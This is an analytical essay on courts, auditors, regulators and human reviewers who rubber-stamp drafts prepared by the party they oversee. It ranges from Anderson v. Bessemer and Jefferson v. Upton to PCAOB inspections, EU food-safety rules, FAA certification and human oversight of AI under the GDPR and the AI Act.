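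The main American precedent arose from a hiring dispute in Bessemer City, North Carolina. In 1975 a committee of four men and one woman chose a 24-year-old man over Anderson, a 39-year-old teacher, to run the city's recreation programme. She sued for sex discrimination. The trial judge announced in a memorandum that she had won, set out his essential findings and asked her lawyer to expand them. The city objected to the lawyer's draft at length, and the judge's final findings differed considerably from that draft. An appeal court examined the findings unusually closely because of how he had prepared them, and overturned them.

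In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court restored Anderson's victory. The justices criticised judges who copy a winner's draft word for word, but said that even then "the findings are those of the court", in a passage that LLRX reprints. An appeal court can overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous. It must accept any account of the facts that is plausible on the whole record, even if it would have weighed the evidence differently. Anderson's judge had not copied the draft verbatim, so the justices did not need to rule on verbatim copying, but later courts have treated their remark about it as binding anyway.

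Appeal judges have practical reasons for tolerating copied findings. The trial judge heard the witnesses, a copied finding may well be true, and a new trial is expensive for both sides. Appeal judges also cannot easily find out what the trial judge was thinking. They therefore presume that the judge acted properly and leave the losing party to prove otherwise. In *Cuyler v. Allstate* (2007), a man complained that a Georgia judge had asked the insurer's lawyer to write the order against him. He lost the point because he had not supplied a transcript of the hearing and had no other evidence of impropriety.

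Reading the record exposes some false findings. In *Prowell v. State* (2001), Indiana's supreme court noticed that part of a ruling was nearly identical to text from other cases. The ruling stated that a prisoner's new lawyers had had five extra years to investigate, when they had had just over a year. The supreme court could see this error because the dates were in the file. But when the disputed finding is that one witness was more believable than another, an appeal court defers because it assumes the trial judge compared them. If the judge signed the winning lawyer's draft without comparing them, the appeal court is deferring to that lawyer.

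Some courts review copied findings more strictly without rejecting them automatically. The Massachusetts court in *Cormier v. Carty* (1980) called for stricter scrutiny of findings that lack a "badge of personal analysis", and the federal court in *Ramey Construction Company* wanted appeal judges to read such findings more critically. *Ramey* also quotes Judge Frank's observation that a strong impression of the facts often "gives way when it comes to expressing that impression on paper", a test that judges skip when they sign somebody else's explanation.

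### Evidence that can rebut the presumption

Canada's leading case on judicial copying concerned a boy born with brain damage after his mother's uterus ruptured in hospital. The trial judge found the hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable and awarded $4 million, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013). Mondaq's *Judicial cut and paste as acceptable as ever* reports that he had copied 321 of his 368 paragraphs from the plaintiffs' submissions. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports that two of the three appeal judges thought copying on this scale displaced the presumption of impartiality and ordered a new trial.

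The Supreme Court disagreed. It asked whether a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would conclude that the judge had failed to consider the issues and decide them independently. The judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' important arguments, which suggested that he had thought about them. That is fair evidence about the arguments he rejected, but he could still have accepted the others without checking them.

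After rejecting the challenge to the judge's copied reasons, the justices examined the merits and upheld the judgment against only one of the five defendants, according to Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013). The case does not prove that the judge failed to think, but it shows that a court gives little reassurance about a decision when it finds only that the judge may have thought independently.

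England's Court of Appeal ruled similarly in *Crinion v. IG Markets* (2013), in which a spread-betting firm sued customers over their losses. About 94% of the words in the trial judgment came from the closing submissions of the firm's barrister, and the file's properties still listed him as its author. The appeal judges called the practice unacceptable but dismissed the appeal because the trial judge's own additions showed that he had considered the customers' case. Sir Stephen Sedley, one of the appeal judges, said technology had made such copying "seductively easy" and also "embarrassingly easy" to demonstrate. It is no longer so easy to demonstrate if a judge has a language model reword the submissions first.

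Appeals against copied rulings have succeeded when the rulings showed none of the judge's own reasoning. ABlawg (2012) describes *University of Alberta v. Chang*, in which the judgments consisted of excerpts pasted from both sides' written arguments, and the appeal court ordered a new hearing. In *Clifford v. Klein* (1983), a judge in Maine asked only the winning side's lawyer for a draft and did not explain why that side had won. The evidence was long and conflicting, so the appeal court concluded that the lawyer could not have guessed the judge's reasons.

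When a judge states the main reasons for a decision before seeing a draft, as the judge in Anderson did, anyone can compare the draft with those reasons. Alaska's courts make this comparison and treat it as an error for a judge to adopt, without explanation, a draft that departs substantially from what the judge said in court.

### How Lawrence Jefferson proved that a judge had not reviewed a draft

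Lawrence Jefferson received a death sentence in Georgia in 1986 for killing a co-worker. A car had run over his head when he was two, and a psychologist working for his lawyers had recommended in writing that they have him tested for brain damage, but they did not. Jefferson later argued that this failure had made his sentencing unfair, and in 1992 a state judge rejected the claim in an order that a lawyer for the state had written.

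In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), the US Supreme Court listed three situations it had not considered when it earlier tolerated judges copying one side's draft: the judge asks for the draft privately, gives the other side no chance to criticise it or offer its own, or signs findings that contain evidence he has not read them. The justices did not decide whether these would make an order unreliable. They sent the case back so that lower courts could find out what had happened.

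The Eleventh Circuit's *Lawrence Jefferson v. GDCP Warden* (2019) describes how a judge came to sign an order drafted by the state. The judge's law clerk had telephoned the state's lawyer and asked for an order rejecting the claim, apparently without saying how to resolve conflicts in the evidence. The judge changed only the concluding sentence and the date before signing. Jefferson's side identified 21 uncorrected errors, including a reference on the first page to aggravated "batty". The order also discussed and rejected an affidavit from a lawyer who had never submitted one and whom nobody had contacted about the case, much the same kind of error as the AI-invented cases in Georgia, but made by a human drafter.

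These facts removed the presumption that the findings were correct, which changed the outcome. In 2009 the same appeal court had ruled against Jefferson, relying on a signed finding that the psychologist had told the lawyers further tests would be a waste of time. When a federal judge heard the witnesses again, the psychologist denied saying this, and the judge believed him. The appeal court upheld an order for a new sentencing.

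Few litigants could repeat this success. Jefferson's lawyers learned of the private request because the state's lawyer sent them a copy of the draft, and the appeal court praised her for it. Lawyers had to question people about events more than 20 years earlier, and the judge who signed the order had died in 2000. Jefferson had also filed his federal case one day before the effective date of a 1996 law that requires federal courts to defer more to state courts. In *Pye v. Warden* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit distinguished his case because that decision had applied the older, stricter standard.

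### Criticism without consequences

Appeal courts often condemn copying and then uphold the copied decision. In 1985 and again in 1986, the federal appeal court in Chicago criticised one trial judge for copying. When it received another of his rulings that year, with paragraphs from the winner's brief pasted in "without even the courtesy of retyping", it wrote, "We trust the practice will now cease." In 1990 it reviewed a ruling by a judge who had adopted the reasons in an entire brief. Montana's supreme court told trial judges in 1981 that they relied too heavily on winners' drafts. A year later it still disapproved of the "continuing practice", and one justice complained that "we seem to do nothing about it".

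These warnings may have discouraged some judges from copying, but nobody counted the copied rulings before and after them. The warnings had few consequences for the judges, as was also the case for an Alabama trial judge who had signed an 89-page draft within one working day. Ulate quotes a federal appeal judge who said of reading it all in that time, "It just can't be done!" The appeal judge's court criticised the "procedural shortcut" in a footnote but upheld the order.

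Judges have faced discipline more readily for secret dealings with one side than for copying. Ohio's supreme court publicly reprimanded a judge in 2009 who had privately asked a prosecutor to prepare a sentencing order. By contrast, when a litigant complained that a federal judge had copied about 55% of the other side's brief into a ruling, the judge who handled the complaint in 2011 found no misconduct.

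Ulate proposes that appeal courts give no deference to a prosecutor's draft if there is evidence that the judge did not review it critically, or if the defence had no chance to reply. This could work better than another warning because prosecutors, who would risk losing that deference on appeal, would also have a reason to want the judge to read, correct and explain the order. But appeal judges would have to do more of the fact-finding themselves, usually without hearing the witnesses.

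### What the Texas two-draft rule shows

The Texas statute on death-penalty reviews already requires that both sides "shall file" proposed findings for the judge to consider before ruling, as many reformers want. Yet Harris County judges adopted every finding the prosecution proposed in 96% of contested sets.

The dates in the file will sometimes reveal that a judge broke this rule by signing before the second draft arrived. A judge who waits for both drafts but ignores one leaves no trace, because judges do not have to explain why they prefer one version of a disputed fact. Steiker and colleagues argue that the practice lasted mainly because higher courts accepted the results. A 2002 study found that the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals had adopted trial judges' findings and conclusions unchanged in 92% of the cases examined.

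The same court looked much more closely when a judge sided with the prisoner. In Eric Cathey's case, a trial judge held a five-day hearing, adopted the prisoner's draft findings and recommended relief on her last day in office. The appeal court rejected her findings in a long opinion that mentioned the timing. It had not raised that concern when it accepted many prosecution drafts that departing judges signed in their last days. Trial judges therefore risked close review if they adopted the prisoner's draft, but not if they ignored it.

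The Texas record is poor evidence that rival drafts are useless. Milgrom and Roberts's model assumes a reader who compares the two accounts and wants the right answer, and many Harris County judges had reasons not to look closely, including elections, heavy workloads and past careers as prosecutors. The rule also took effect in 1995 as part of a new procedure, so there is no earlier period under the same procedure to compare with. The record does show that requiring each side to file a draft does not oblige the judge to read both.

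A stronger rule would make the judge explain, for each important disputed fact, why one side's evidence was more convincing. Steiker and colleagues doubt that a statute requiring "independent" findings would be enough, because judges could tinker with the prosecution's wording and call the result their own. They think the appeal court could do more by sending such cases back. They also suggest federal courts look for signs that the judge made no real decision, such as signing too soon after the filing, relying only on the prosecution's evidence or refusing to allow necessary fact-finding. Their most radical option is to abolish the state stage and have a federal judge decide the disputed facts from scratch.

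### Certifying AI-assisted drafts in Georgia

Several judges in Fulton County, Georgia, have made whoever files a draft responsible for checking it. Schwall (2025), in *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*, requires anyone who prepares a brief or proposed order using AI "in any capacity" to name the tool and certify, under penalty of perjury, that they have checked the document and that every citation exists and supports the point. Ellerbe (2026) and Emadi (2026) issued orders with nearly identical terms. All three judges can strike out a filing, impose sanctions or refer a lawyer for discipline, and none will accept a mistake or lack of time as an excuse.

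Anyone with a legal database can expose a false citation. Undisclosed AI use is much harder to detect, and a lawyer who doesn't disclose it also avoids signing the special certificate. Requiring a certificate for every filing, regardless of who or what wrote it, would close this gap and also cover false citations copied from someone else's AI-written brief.

No published count compares false citations in these judges' courts before and after the certification orders. The certificate may make some lawyers check, because it reminds them at the right moment and removes the excuse that they didn't know. But lawyers already had a professional duty not to file false authorities. The certification orders also don't require the judge to check anything, and a judge who trusts the certificate may check less. Suppose 5% of proposed orders cite an invented case and the judge catches 60% of those. The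 judge would then sign the remaining faulty orders, which are 2% of all proposed orders. If certification halved the number of faulty drafts but the judge stopped checking, that figure would rise to 2.5%.

A small random check by the court would reduce this risk. If an order had as many invented cases as the one in *Payne*, a clerk who looked up a random quarter of its citations would probably find at least one invented case and could then return the whole draft.

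### Inspecting auditors' work

Auditing has gone further than the courts in checking the reviewers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The board inspects the largest firms every year and most smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select particular audits, read the working papers and question the auditors. They can catch an auditor who accepted a client-prepared schedule without testing it, even if the figures were correct.

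Some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated earnings. The comparison is useful because all the companies sold shares in the same market, but countries that admit foreign inspectors may also have stricter regulators of their own.

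DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors found higher rates of deficiencies, auditors responded by issuing more adverse opinions on the internal controls of clients whose accounts were misstated. A misstatement suggests that there was a weakness to find, so this result comes closer than most archival evidence to measuring how often auditors miss weaknesses.

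In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) studied the effect of inspections by using their different start dates for different auditors. Share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news once the companies' auditors came under the new inspection regime, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This is only indirect evidence that the inspections were effective, since an ineffective inspection could also reassure investors.

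Unlike Duflo and colleagues, who randomly assigned back-checks in Gujarat, none of these researchers assigned inspections at random. Still, they used different designs and their results point in the same direction. Together, these results are the best evidence that a permanent legal rule has improved the review of documents that the overseen party prepares.

Inspections have not eliminated weak audits. PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in about 34% of the audits they examined in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures do not measure the trend across all audits, because inspectors choose many of the audits because they are riskier and change their focus from year to year.

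The inspected firms can also cheat. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for altering past audit work and because some of its staff had obtained confidential PCAOB information about which audits inspectors would examine. An auditor who knows which files an inspector will open can improve only those files.

### Making omissions visible in food-safety dossiers

The EU changed its food-safety law after the dispute over glyphosate. Since March 2021, Regulation 2019/1381 has required companies and laboratories to notify the European Food Safety Authority, before work begins, of studies commissioned to support an application. The authority publishes the studies companies submit, except for confidential details, and consults the public on them.

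Officials can compare the list of notified studies with the dossier. If a study is missing and the company cannot justify its absence, the application can be declared invalid or delayed. Notification addresses the problem in Milgrom and Roberts's argument that arises when a manufacturer may have no study. A regulator who knows that a study exists can ask for it and draw a conclusion if the company withholds it.

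Evidence from before the change suggests that companies did leave studies out. In *Non-disclosure of Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies Obstructs the Safety Assessment of Pesticides in the European Union*, Mie and Rudén (2023) compared what pesticide companies had given American and European regulators. Companies had submitted 35 studies on harm to the developing brain to American regulators but had not disclosed nine of them to the EU authorities, so no reviewer could have found those nine by reading the European dossiers more carefully.

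A fair test of the new rule would repeat this comparison for studies begun after March 2021. The duty to notify does not cover older studies, which many pesticides still rely on. The regulation also does not stop an authority from copying a company's assessment, as BfR did, although publication makes it easier for outsiders to check the official report against the original studies.

### Aircraft certification after the 737 MAX

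The US Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf. It cannot delegate decisions on critical design features until it has examined the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react.

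These rules closely target the omissions in the MAX's certification, and the law adds penalties for hiding information. But the FAA still has to find out that something is missing, and it may not be able to tell from the documents alone.

The act also required an outside panel to examine Boeing's delegated unit. In February 2024 the panel reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other employees on safety culture. It found that a reorganisation had made interference with the unit's staff less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. An employee who approves Boeing's designs for the government but is paid by Boeing is in a similar position to Gujarat's auditors before the trial.

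Boeing has regained some of its authority to issue final airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a newly built aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had stopped the company from issuing them for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years and, from 29 September, let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, in alternate weeks with the FAA. This authority does not include approving the design itself.

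FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff alternate weeks, so their results can be compared. If the inspectors found many more faults, that would suggest Boeing was missing some. Nobody can tell from the number of crashes whether the law has worked, because fatal accidents are rare and a weak review may do no visible harm for years.

### Human oversight of AI

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Under official guidance, an organisation cannot avoid this rule by having an employee just click "approve", because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

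Courts have sometimes examined whether human review of automated decisions was real. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court considered a case in which some Uber drivers had lost their accounts after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. In the same year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. These rulings give people a way to challenge rubber-stamping, but only if they learn how the organisation decided and can afford to sue.

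Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign trained people with the authority to oversee them. Regulators can demand documents and logs, but the act does not set a maximum miss rate. The EU has postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so there is no evidence yet of their effect.

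Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the protection the policies require of them. A government can then adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a human will correct it, and blame that human when it fails. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, which shows how a human signature can make an automated process look more careful than it is.

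People do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with the help of a risk score. During this real work, an unplanned technical fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation in those cases. But the staff had other information about each family, and a reviewer who sees only the AI's draft may not do as well.

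Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that a person may be involved in a decision to explain it, to treat somebody with dignity or to take responsibility, as well as to correct errors. They say lawmakers should therefore specify which job they want done and give the person the means to do it. This is a reason to keep people involved even when they catch few errors, but it does not justify overstating to the public how many they catch.

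Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision before they use it, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. He does not propose simply removing the humans. A benefits office, for example, could gather that evidence by seeding errors and measuring how many its staff catch under a normal workload, then delay the system if they miss most of them. Managers would have to repeat the test as the software and staff changed.

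Academic conferences face a related problem when authors submit papers largely written by AI. For its 2027 meeting, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video of an author explaining each paper. The programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) argues that AI has made it easier to write important papers without understanding them. Unlike a certificate, which only records a promise, the rule tests the person who approved the draft. Even so, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier years, though there might have been more without the rule. An author could also read out an explanation written by AI, but unexpected questions from a reviewer would be harder to prepare for.
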